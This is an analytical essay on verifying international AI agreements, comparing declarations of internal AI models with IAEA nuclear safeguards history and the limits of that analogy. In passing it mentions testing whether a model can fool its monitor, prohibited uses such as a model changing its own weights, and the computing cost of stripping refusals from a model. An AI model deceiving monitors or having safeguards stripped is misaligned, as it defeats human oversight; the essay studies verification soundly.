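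The lack of independent information is the hardest weakness to fix. Customers, researchers and journalists reveal things about a public model, but most of what regulators know about an internal one comes from its developer. Some proposals would give regulators strong powers to ask for more. A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and weights. But officials would have to know which company to ask, and the bill's ban on noncompliant deployment would apply only once a model left the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper warn that a company could break the rules for years unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

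A legislature could define "extensively" and require more frequent reports, but neither change would let it confirm that a company had reported every model. New York's register identifies developers, so officials at least know whom to ask. US nuclear regulators have much more information, from inspectors at the plants and real-time access to monitoring data.

### What a declaration might contain

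Charnock and colleagues propose questions about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of internally deployed models, for companies to answer in reports to the public and to regulators. The table below adapts these questions to an international declaration of one model. The first two rows are additions, and the model and all the entries are invented.

| Field | Sample entry | Who sees the full entry |
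|---|---|---|
| Identity | "Model K", its developer, and a digital fingerprint of its weights | Both states |
| Training and first use | 3 × 10²⁶ operations; staff began using it on March 3 | Both states |
| Relation to public models | Larger than the company's public model, from the same family | State A's regulator at first, state B after a delay |
| Difference in capabilities | Much better at finding software flaws, about equal in biology | Both states |
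| Benchmark scores | Results on two public tests of AI research and software engineering | Both states |
| Share of internal inference | 40%, averaged over the past month | State A's regulator; state B gets a broad range |
| Tasks | Writing code, generating training data | Both states, in general terms |
| Autonomy and human review | Works for up to eight hours unsteered; experts review 30% of its changes to the training process | State A's regulator |
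| Safeguards and their tests | Monitoring and logging of all use; testers tried to get the model to fool the monitor | State A's regulator; state B gets a summary |
| Prohibited uses | Changing its own weights, releasing code without approval | Both states |
| Access | About 900 employees, in two tiers | State A's regulator |

The developer would update the entry after any significant change in how it used the model or after 90 days, whichever came first, as Charnock and colleagues recommend. The fingerprint would identify only the version in use on the filing date.

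A declaration would also need to state the total number of internal models. Charnock and colleagues considered asking companies how many internal deployments were running at once, but gave this a lower priority than questions about what the models do. For a state worried about undeclared models, the total is more important, because it is a specific claim that inspectors could disprove by finding one extra model.

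Developers have reasons to resist even this much disclosure. The share of computing a company devotes to internal models could reveal its research strategy, and information about a model's family could alert competitors to a new training run long before release. News that a company had moved a lot of computing to internal research could also push its competitors to do the same. A description of the company's safeguards could help someone get around them.

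Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can publish general summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside assessors in confidence. This has some precedent. Anthropic has shared internal material with METR, and SB 53 already keeps the quarterly summaries out of public records. The reply is fairly convincing for a domestic law, because California's emergency office doesn't build AI models and so gains no commercial advantage from knowing how Anthropic divides its chips.

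Under an international agreement between rival states A and B, if the details went only to state A's regulator, state B would have to trust the government it was trying to check. But if state B received them, its own developers might benefit. The "who sees" column above is a compromise, in which state B learns that the model exists and roughly what it can do, but not how the company uses it to gain an advantage. State A could also give state B a cryptographic fingerprint of the full entry, with random data mixed in so that nobody could guess the contents. Inspectors who later saw the entry could use the fingerprint to confirm that state A hadn't changed it.

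The fingerprint still wouldn't show whether the entry had been true in the first place. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company's report may be hard to verify, but think developers have little incentive to mislead, partly because a written record could be used against them later. That risk might deter a company with a reputation to protect, but it would be much less likely to deter a government that had already decided to break the agreement.

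## How did nuclear inspectors come to look for undeclared facilities?

For about twenty years, nuclear inspectors also worked mainly from what governments told them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In 1971 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees it, approved a standard text for safeguards agreements, INFCIRC/153.

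The text of the standard safeguards agreement already covered completeness, meaning whether a state had declared all its nuclear material. Its opening paragraphs give the IAEA the right and the duty to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). But inspectors spent nearly all their time on material that the state had declared, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history from the US Brookhaven National Laboratory.

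### Counting the declared material

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either is the hardest part of building a bomb. About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, and the IAEA counts uranium as highly enriched at 20% or more. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it.

The inspectors' main method resembles bookkeeping. Each plant consists of one or more "material balance areas". For each area, the operator calculates how much material should be there by taking the opening stock, adding what came in or was produced, and subtracting what left. Staff then measure what is there, and inspectors check with their own measurements. The difference between the calculated and measured amounts is called "material unaccounted for".

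Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 150 kg and ships 160 kg. The books show 390 kg, but the measured stock is 388.5 kg, so 1.5 kg is unaccounted for. It may have been stolen, but a measurement error of half a percent, or nearly 2 kg, could also explain the difference.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again on each visit. An intact seal suggests that nobody has opened a container since the last measurement, and a camera above a fuel pond records anyone who lifts fuel out. They also make it harder to replace fuel with dummies or borrow material from another plant while inspectors are visiting, two of the tricks listed in the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary.

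The inspectors also need to know how much missing material matters and how quickly they must notice it. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The timeliness goal is how quickly inspectors aim to detect the sudden removal of that amount. It depends on the form of the material, because some forms need much more work before they can go into a bomb. The table combines figures from the IAEA's 2022 glossary with timeliness goals from the 2001 edition. Those goals apply where the agency has not concluded that a state has no undeclared activities.

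| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as a pure compound such as an oxide | The same | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

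These goals are compromises. A state that had everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in less than the month inspectors allow themselves. The quantities may also be too large. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Using the lower figure would require about twice as many inspections, which the IAEA could hardly afford.

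Inspectors can calculate the probability that accounting will detect a diversion of declared material. The 2001 glossary gives 90% as a "high" probability and 20% as a "low" one, with false alarms usually held to 5% or less. Inspectors cannot calculate this for a hidden plant, because they have no list of its contents from which to draw a sample.

### The buildings next door in Iraq

Iraq had a standard safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research center at Al Tuwaitha. Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory there. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed measuring points inside these facilities.

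After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN Security Council resolution gave the IAEA much wider powers in Iraq. Inspectors discovered that Iraqi scientists had worked on a bomb program in other buildings on the same site. The scientists had separated plutonium, converted uranium into forms suitable for enrichment, and built and tested machines that enrich uranium with magnets. Iraq also had larger undeclared plants around the country, including two for magnetic enrichment at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat. By August 1991, the IAEA's Director General had reported Iraq's non-compliance to the Board (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck 2010, the second volume of the Brookhaven history).

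The program as a whole broke Iraq's agreement, but Iraq had no duty to report some important parts of it. Iraq produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate at Al Qaim, which it didn't have to report because the concentrate wasn't yet pure enough for the rules to apply. It also didn't have to report the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, because the workshops held no nuclear material. Foreign suppliers didn't have to tell the IAEA what equipment they had sold to Iraq. And a state didn't have to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so Iraq could build most of a large enrichment plant in secret without yet being in breach.

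Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that many people had tacitly assumed national intelligence services would spot any secret program and tell the IAEA where to look. At least one government did suspect Tarmiya before the war, although it expected to find centrifuges there rather than magnets. But the IAEA heard about the site only when its first postwar team was about to leave for Iraq. Even with an earlier tip, it might not have been able to act. It could request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but officials regarded this as a confrontational step that required compelling evidence, and the IAEA had rarely requested one.

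Tips were very useful once inspectors had the power to follow them up. Governments told the second inspection team where Iraq was hiding enrichment equipment, and directed the sixth to a large store of documents about its weapons program.

### What the samples showed in North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The country declared a reactor at Yongbyon and a large reprocessing plant there, which it called a "radiochemical laboratory." Officials said they had separated plutonium only once, from a few dozen damaged fuel rods, and had obtained less than 100 grams.

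Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and wiped surfaces inside the plant with cloths. After chemists purify plutonium, it slowly produces another element, americium, so the ratio between the two indicates when they purified it. The samples pointed to several rounds of reprocessing rather than one.

The United States then gave the IAEA satellite photographs of two undeclared structures near the plant. They appeared to be radioactive waste stores that North Korea had tried to disguise. Inspectors could have used the waste to work out how much plutonium North Korea had made. When the IAEA asked to visit, North Korea refused, saying the structures were military sites. In 1993, Director General Hans Blix formally requested a special inspection, and North Korea refused again. The Board demanded one within three months, and North Korea responded by threatening to leave the NPT. The Board then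 found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council, which couldn't make it comply either.

The IAEA had detected a false declaration within a year under the old rules, but conditions were favorable because the suspicious activity was at or beside a declared site, where inspectors could already take samples. A distant reprocessing plant would have left no traces at Yongbyon. North Korea's refusal helped convince other governments that it was cheating, but it also prevented inspectors from determining how much plutonium the country had.

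South Africa showed what inspectors could learn when a government cooperated. It joined the NPT in 1991 without mentioning its past weapons program, but let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary. In the Kalahari Desert, they investigated a shaft for nuclear tests hidden under a concrete pad used for car maintenance. Their questions about this and other discrepancies contributed to South Africa's decision in 1993 to disclose that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. It then let inspectors interview the program's former managers and workers.

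### From 1991 to the Additional Protocol

The IAEA first made changes that required no new treaty. In 1992 its Board asked states to report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1993 the Board set up a voluntary system for reporting trade in nuclear equipment, and in 1995 it accepted environmental sampling wherever inspectors already had access.

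Other changes needed states' consent. A program called 93+2, which began in 1993, separated these from the measures the IAEA could introduce on its own authority. The IAEA drafted a new legal text, which a committee open to all IAEA members negotiated from July 1996 to April 1997. In May 1997 the Board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement.

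Governments that wanted stronger inspections had to compromise with those worried about the burden on industry. For example, the IAEA had proposed that states report their imports and exports of equipment and that the agency verify those transfers. The final text requires routine reports only of exports, with no systematic verification. The lists of reportable equipment also leave out both equipment for turning nuclear material into a weapon and dual-use items, which have nuclear and ordinary uses.

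A state without nuclear weapons doesn't have to sign the Protocol, but if it does, it must accept all of the measures (Rockwood, 2018, *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States*). The five countries that the NPT recognizes as nuclear powers could choose which measures to accept. The United States accepted all of them, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their dealings with states without nuclear weapons.

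### How the Protocol works

A state makes its first declaration within 180 days and updates most of it every May. It must describe every building on each nuclear site and provide a map. It also reports uranium mines, government-backed research on the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining to waste), factories that make items such as centrifuge rotors, and its plans for the next ten years. It must make "every reasonable effort" to find and report private research on enrichment or reprocessing. The IAEA had lacked most of this information about Iraq.

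The IAEA compares a state's declaration with its inspection results, satellite pictures, published research and tips from governments. If a supplier country reports exporting centrifuge parts, the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm the delivery, and that state has 60 days to reply. If the answer doesn't match the supplier's report, the importing state normally gets a chance to explain before the IAEA requests a visit. The IAEA can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

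A visit under the Protocol is called complementary access. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, with their reasons. If they are already at a nuclear site for an inspection, they can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. In Iraq, this rule would have given inspectors access to the buildings next to the ones they were inspecting at Al Tuwaitha.

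Inspectors can look around, measure radiation and take environmental samples. At some locations, such as a declared factory for centrifuge parts, they can also check production and shipping records. An inspector takes a sample by wiping a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory then analyzes the collected particles one by one. If a particle contains 60% uranium-235, someone enriched that uranium, regardless of what is in the official records. But the particle might have come from somewhere else, perhaps on secondhand equipment.

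The state can ask for managed access, which restricts what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, safety or information that could help others build a bomb. For example, the state might cover a machine or take the inspectors in by a particular route. But the restrictions must not prevent the inspectors from getting credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared material or activity.

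Each year, the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state. A state with both a standard agreement and the Protocol in force can receive the "broader conclusion" that all of its nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. To draw it, the IAEA must have found no sign that the state diverted declared material, misused declared plants or had undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The conclusion depends on how thoroughly the IAEA has looked and how much other governments have told it, so it does not prove that nothing is hidden. In June 2026 the European Union noted that 75 states had the broader conclusion, while the IAEA was still evaluating 63 others.

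States also benefit from the broader conclusion, because the IAEA can then carry out fewer routine checks on their declared material. Rockwood surveyed 20 states that had adopted the Protocol, and almost all reported fewer visits from inspectors afterwards. The states also described extra work at the start, including new laws and training, but thought the benefits outweighed it.

### What inspectors still can't do

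The Protocol limits where and when inspectors can search. They may not check the declaration "mechanistically or systematically", so they can't work through every building it lists. They must come during normal working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and its officials can accompany them.

Inspectors' powers are strongest at declared nuclear sites, where the state must give them access to any place they choose. At a place the state never declared, they can take environmental samples. They can use other methods there, such as looking around or measuring radiation, only if the samples don't resolve the question. A state that is "unable" to provide access can offer a neighboring location or answer the question another way, and the text doesn't define "unable". Inspectors need separate approval from the Board to sample a wide area in search of unknown facilities.

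The Protocol doesn't list interviews with scientists among inspectors' permitted activities. It also focuses on the production of nuclear material, so a team designing a bomb on computers might have nothing to declare. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it doesn't let one government request a challenge inspection of another.

The Additional Protocol has no blanket exemption for military bases. *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017) notes that both the standard agreement and the Protocol permit the IAEA to enter military facilities. If a state refuses, the Director General can call for a special inspection, possibly with the Board's approval, and the Board can report the state to the Security Council. North Korea had already shown that a determined government could resist these measures.

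### How the hidden programs came to light

| Case | Who first raised the suspicion | What inspectors then established | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | At least one government suspected Tarmiya before the 1991 war | Secret enrichment, plutonium separation and weapons work at many sites | Inspectors missed the program for years, then uncovered much of it within months of the war |
| North Korea | US officials doubted the declaration, and the IAEA's own samples contradicted it | Several rounds of reprocessing instead of one, but not the total amount of plutonium | Under a year from the first inspections in 1992 to the Board's finding of a breach |
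| Iran (Natanz and Kalaye Electric) | An exiled opposition group, in public, in August 2002 | An enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and past centrifuge tests with uranium at Kalaye Electric | 6 months to the first visit to Natanz, 12 to sampling at Kalaye and 14 to Iran's admission |
| Syria (Dair Alzour) | Israel, which bombed the site in September 2007; the US briefed the IAEA in April 2008 | The destroyed building was very likely an undeclared reactor | 9 months from the bombing to the first visit, and more than 3 years to the conclusion |

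Iran had been developing centrifuges for 18 years by the time it acknowledged the program to the IAEA in 2003. Secretly building the Natanz plant was arguably legal, because Iran hadn't yet accepted the 1992 change on early reporting. The clearer violation was at Kalaye Electric, a company in Tehran. Officials first said the company had made centrifuge parts but never tested them with uranium. They delayed sampling until August 2003, after workers had extensively altered the building. The samples still contained enriched uranium particles that didn't fit Iran's account, and in October Iran admitted to the tests. The IAEA later found evidence that most of the highly enriched particles in Iran had arrived on imported parts, as Iran had said. Sampling had helped reveal undeclared work, but the results could have misled anyone who assumed every particle was made in Iran.

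The delay did more damage to the evidence in Syria. By the time inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had cleared away the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium, but Syria refused follow-up visits. In May 2011 the IAEA could say only that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor.

In three of the four cases, the first suspicion came from outside the IAEA, and in North Korea it came from both inside and outside the agency at about the same time. Inspectors were much better at testing a suspicion than at finding a site that nobody had mentioned. But the table can't show how often they miss a program, because it includes only programs that somebody discovered.

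It also provides little evidence about the Protocol itself, because none of the four states had it in force when the suspicion arose. South Korea provides a more direct test. Its Protocol took effect in February 2004, and that August the government told the IAEA that scientists at a state laboratory had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. The government said it had learned of the experiment while preparing its new declaration. The Protocol helped the government find out what its own scientists had done, but the experiment was small and the government was willing to admit it.

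### Who accepts these inspections now?

The IAEA counted 144 states with an Additional Protocol in force in June 2025. Of these, 138 also had comprehensive safeguards, and the other six were the five recognized nuclear powers and India. Somalia and Guinea have since joined, bringing the number with both to 140, according to a June 2026 statement by Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna, *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*. The total number of states with an Additional Protocol in force is therefore 146.

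The IAEA still treats the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, differently from other states. Its finding on them, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, covers only nuclear material "in selected facilities" and doesn't address whether they have undeclared facilities.

Iran signed the Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the rules voluntarily until 2006 and again under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped in February 2021. Inspectors have had no complementary access in Iran since then. The IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, states that the agency can't give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material or activities.

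Even checks on declared material have largely stopped in Iran. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. It agreed on inspection procedures with the IAEA in September but declared the agreement void in November. Israel and the United States attacked again in February 2026. In the three months before the June 2026 report, the IAEA had access to only one site, the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, which it inspected at the start of June.

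The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% just before the 2025 attacks. This uranium contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's timeliness goal for such material is one month, but inspectors have been unable to verify it for nearly 18 months. Satellite pictures have shown vehicles near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran kept some of it, but the IAEA doesn't know where the stockpile is now.

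Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025. The attacks began before inspectors could visit, and in June 2026 the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was. By November the agency was "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

At an IAEA Board meeting on November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The IAEA maintains that Iran can't suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but it cannot force Iran to let its inspectors in.

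## How well does the nuclear comparison fit AI models?

Many plans for checking AI agreements borrow from nuclear inspections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and these works often discuss the IAEA as a template for an AI body. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the NPT and the IAEA together as one of the clearest precedents for governing advanced AI. The comparison fits the chips that produce an AI model fairly well, the model itself much less well, and a treaty between the United States and China worst of all.

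| Element | Nuclear safeguards | AI models | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material, the plants that hold it and, under the Additional Protocol, related sites and research | Models, and perhaps the chips and data centers behind them | Good for chips, poor for models |
| What is scarce | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips, but not a finished model, since anyone with one copy can make more | Good for chips |
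| What leaves a trace | Particles whose isotopes show what a plant did | Heat and power use, which show that machines are running but not what they compute | Poor |
| How fast it can be copied or moved | Nobody can copy uranium, and moving it takes shielding or special containers | A model crosses a fast network in minutes, and chips travel as ordinary freight | Poor |
| How much of it matters | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | No agreed amount, and the computing needed for a given ability falls every year | Poor |
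| How soon a breach pays off | Days to a year to turn material into bomb parts | Months if the state must train the model, almost at once if it has a copy | Partial |

### Are chips the fissile material?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes the nuclear comparison furthest, arguing that governments should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Both are very hard to make. The amount of computing power largely determines what an AI model can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences the size of a nuclear explosion.

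Advanced chips are easier to control than uranium in that few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the sole maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that uranium mines and processing equipment are more widely spread. High-end AI chips also have few uses besides large-scale AI, so Baker and colleagues argue that inspectors could track them without prying into much else. Inspectors couldn't do the same with electricity or water, which data centers also consume in bulk but which have many other uses.

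A register of chips could therefore work somewhat like the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material, a parallel that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise prefer tracking chips through their narrow supply chain to relying on finding secret data centers.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares training to enrichment, a chip to a centrifuge and a data center to an enrichment plant. On that view, the counterpart of highly enriched uranium is the finished model. This is more careful than comparing chips to uranium, because a chip does the processing rather than being processed.

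When a state diverts plutonium, its stock shrinks and careful measurement may reveal the gap, but a state that diverts chips to a secret training run still has all of them afterwards. Suppose state A has declared 100,000 chips and uses 29,000 of them for 100 days to train its military model. Inspectors who count the chips in January and again in December will find 100,000 both times. The secret run used about 8% of the year's computing time, and inspectors can notice that only if they have a reliable account of what the chips were doing.

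How well the comparison fits depends on what an agreement restricts. If it only capped the number of AI chips a state could own, Baker and colleagues note, a verifier could ask for declarations of ownership and look for hidden clusters, without checking what anyone computed. Chips would then play almost exactly the same role as fissile material. If the agreement instead set a red line on what models may do, inspectors would have to check what the chips computed.

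### The finished model

The weights of the largest publicly downloadable models total about a terabyte, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*. A 10-gigabit-per-second link, which is ordinary in a data center, could send that much in under 15 minutes. Stolen uranium leaves its owner with less, which an accountant could detect, but sending a copy of the weights leaves the original in place. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* concedes that the release of model weights has no obvious parallel in the spread of nuclear weapons.

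Getting rid of a model is also harder to prove. Under the standard nuclear agreement, safeguards on material end once the IAEA determines that the state has consumed it, diluted it until it is useless or made it practically irrecoverable. When South Africa dismantled its bombs, inspectors could compare the remaining uranium with its production records. State A could delete its military model in front of state B's inspectors and still keep a hidden copy. Barnett thinks it could be infeasible to verify that every copy had been deleted, even if the state had deleted them all.

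For this reason Barnett would rather stop dangerous models from being trained than try to contain them later. Running a model takes so few chips that inspectors who arrived after training would have to watch far smaller sites. They would also lack an advantage that nuclear inspectors usually have, which is that stolen material still needs work before it can explode.

### What could replace a swab?

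Environmental sampling works because enrichment plants release detectable particles even if their owners don't want them to. Baker, who is generally hopeful about the nuclear comparison, finds "no obvious analogues for AI". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats the lack of an analogue as a basic objection to an "IAEA for AI". Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but nobody can measure an AI capability this way, so a new agency might copy the IAEA's structure without having the kind of evidence that makes the IAEA work.

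Heat and electricity use are the closest thing to a trace that the owner can't avoid leaving, but they reveal little about what the computers are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way. The readings can help an inspector find a building full of computers, but the inspector would need other evidence to establish that the computers had trained a forbidden model.

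Records kept by the chips could be much more specific. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power. But engineers designed them for debugging, and the chip's low-level software can access them, so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them the weakest of three designs against a determined cheat. Under a more ambitious proposal, the chip would regularly save a snapshot of the model's weights and send a digital fingerprint of it to a server the inspectors trust. The inspectors could later check the fingerprints against the training the state had declared.

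Such a record might be as informative as a uranium particle, but it would exist only if state A ran its secret model on chips with the recording system intact, which is especially unlikely on a military network built to hide a model. The evidence is also easier to destroy. Uranium particles survived the building work at Kalaye Electric, but a data center stops giving off heat after it is switched off, and a properly wiped drive holds no recoverable data.

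### How much AI is a significant quantity?

The dispute over the IAEA's figure for plutonium is about a factor of two, and the right answer barely changes from year to year.

For AI, it isn't even clear what to measure. If the dangerous object is the finished model, a significant quantity is one copy. Most proposals instead limit the computing used in training. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposed agreements with such limits. One would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, another would ban runs above 10²⁵, and two would set the limit at 10²⁷, so the loosest limit is 1,000 times the strictest.

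The proposal with the 10²⁴ limit would also monitor runs above 10²² operations and clusters as small as 16 H100s, and it would ban further training of an existing model beyond 10²³ operations. The earlier example allowed about that much computation for stripping the refusals from a declared model, so a limit must be roughly this low to cover variants as well as new models.

Any limit will also go out of date, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed has fallen by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Based on these estimates, the table shows how many H100-equivalents a state would need to train, in 100 days, a model as capable as the one from the earlier 10²⁶-operation example.

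| Years from now | Requirement falls 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,700 | 2,900 | 480 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 290 | 8 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 29 | Less than 1 |

After three years, state A would need a sizable data center at the slow rate, or a single chip running for about two weeks at the fast rate. An agreement that banned runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the original requirement, would stop covering this ability after about four years at the slow rate and just over one year at the fast rate.

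The estimates differ so much partly because nobody can observe progress in algorithms directly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates roughly 3.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less computing and found a median of about 10-fold. However, its results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and it calls the method quite unreliable.

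A small hidden cluster may benefit less than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured improvement may come from the growth of computing itself, because some of the new methods help large training runs far more than small ones. If so, state A couldn't get the full gain on 29 chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favored large runs, but adds that developers under a long-term limit on computing might learn to make better use of small ones. A treaty that capped training could therefore encourage the research most useful to a cheat. Barnett would restrict some AI research for this reason, and inspectors would then have to verify that restriction too.

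### The states that safeguards exempt

The political fit is worse than the technical one. Comprehensive safeguards bind only states without nuclear weapons. Kerr and Nikitin list five recognized nuclear powers, which qualified by exploding a nuclear device before January 1, 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These five accept inspections only under voluntary arrangements that cover facilities they have offered.

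The United States' Additional Protocol also lets it deny the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance, and to places and information connected with them. The standard text that other states sign has no such exclusion.

The United States and China are the most likely parties to a first agreement on frontier AI, and both belong to the exempt group. If they copied their own nuclear arrangements, each would choose which of its data centers to open. State A could offer a few commercial sites, keep its military network closed and still comply fully. Barnett expects that governments may refuse to let anyone track the chips in sensitive military data centers. A government that refused would be unable to prove it had nothing to hide there, even if that were true.

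States without nuclear weapons also have a military exemption, though a narrower one. The standard agreement covers only peaceful activities, and its paragraph 14 lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as fueling a submarine. Under the text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the state must tell the IAEA about the activity and promise not to make nuclear explosives with the material. The state and the IAEA agree, as far as possible, on how long the exemption will last. The state reports the total amount and composition of the exempt material, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA has no power to approve the military activity and no right to secret information about it.

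An AI version of this exemption might let state A withdraw 5,000 chips for its armed forces for three years if it promised not to run anything on them that crosses a red line. State B would at least learn that the exemption existed and how large it was, which it wouldn't learn from a treaty that ignored the armed forces. But when state A returned the chips, any model it had trained on them would stay on the military network.

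*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* criticizes the nuclear bargain as a form of domination in which five states keep the weapons they forbid to everyone else. The United States and China could try to impose a similar bargain on the rest of the world for AI, but it wouldn't help either of them find out what the other was hiding.

The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, are a better precedent for an agreement between two equals. According to Baker, the earliest relied on satellites and presumably spies. Later treaties, such as START I, required each side to declare the number, type and location of the weapons covered, and to admit the other's inspectors. Both countries disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Under New START, the host opened the front of a missile but draped a soft cover over the contents, so inspectors could count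 the warheads without seeing their design.

These treaties show that rivals will sometimes open very sensitive military sites to each other if the access is mutual. However, the treaties limited missiles and bombers, which are large, slow to build, and impossible to copy over a network. The IAEA has experience searching for undeclared activity, but mostly in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. An agreement on hidden AI models would have to combine the treaties' mutual access with the IAEA's searches for undeclared activity.

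### Which lessons survive?

Critics have raised most of these differences before. Hatz cites Stewart on how hard digital technology is to detect, Kaushik on how many more uses AI has than a nuclear weapon, and Klyman and Piliero on the role of private companies. Sepasspour adds that AI develops quickly and unpredictably, and Boudreaux and colleagues say that people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't give inspectors a way to find a hidden model.

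*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says most assessments find the IAEA remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards and monitoring for violations, contrary to others who say it has failed and so isn't worth copying. Baker argues more specifically that, although the older safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared plants, the strongest system in each of three families of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure and caught the few serious violations known to have been attempted. This record is encouraging, but it too leaves out any violation that nobody discovered.

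Baker, who later led the RAND work on verification, uses this history to argue for "qualified optimism". Negotiators of an AI treaty would face objections about secrecy, cost and the lack of precedent. Nuclear negotiators overcame objections at least as serious, so AI negotiators could too if engineers first developed secure ways to check chips. The argument is about training on thousands of specialized chips in data centers, and it is persuasive there, but it doesn't extend to a copied model running on two servers.

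In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar boundary from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and secret military uses. They judge agreements to share AI knowledge or chips about as verifiable as comparable deals over civilian nuclear energy. In their view, rules about what data centers compute are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort. That estimate relies on new monitoring hardware and cryptography, because nuclear inspectors never had to prove what a computer did.

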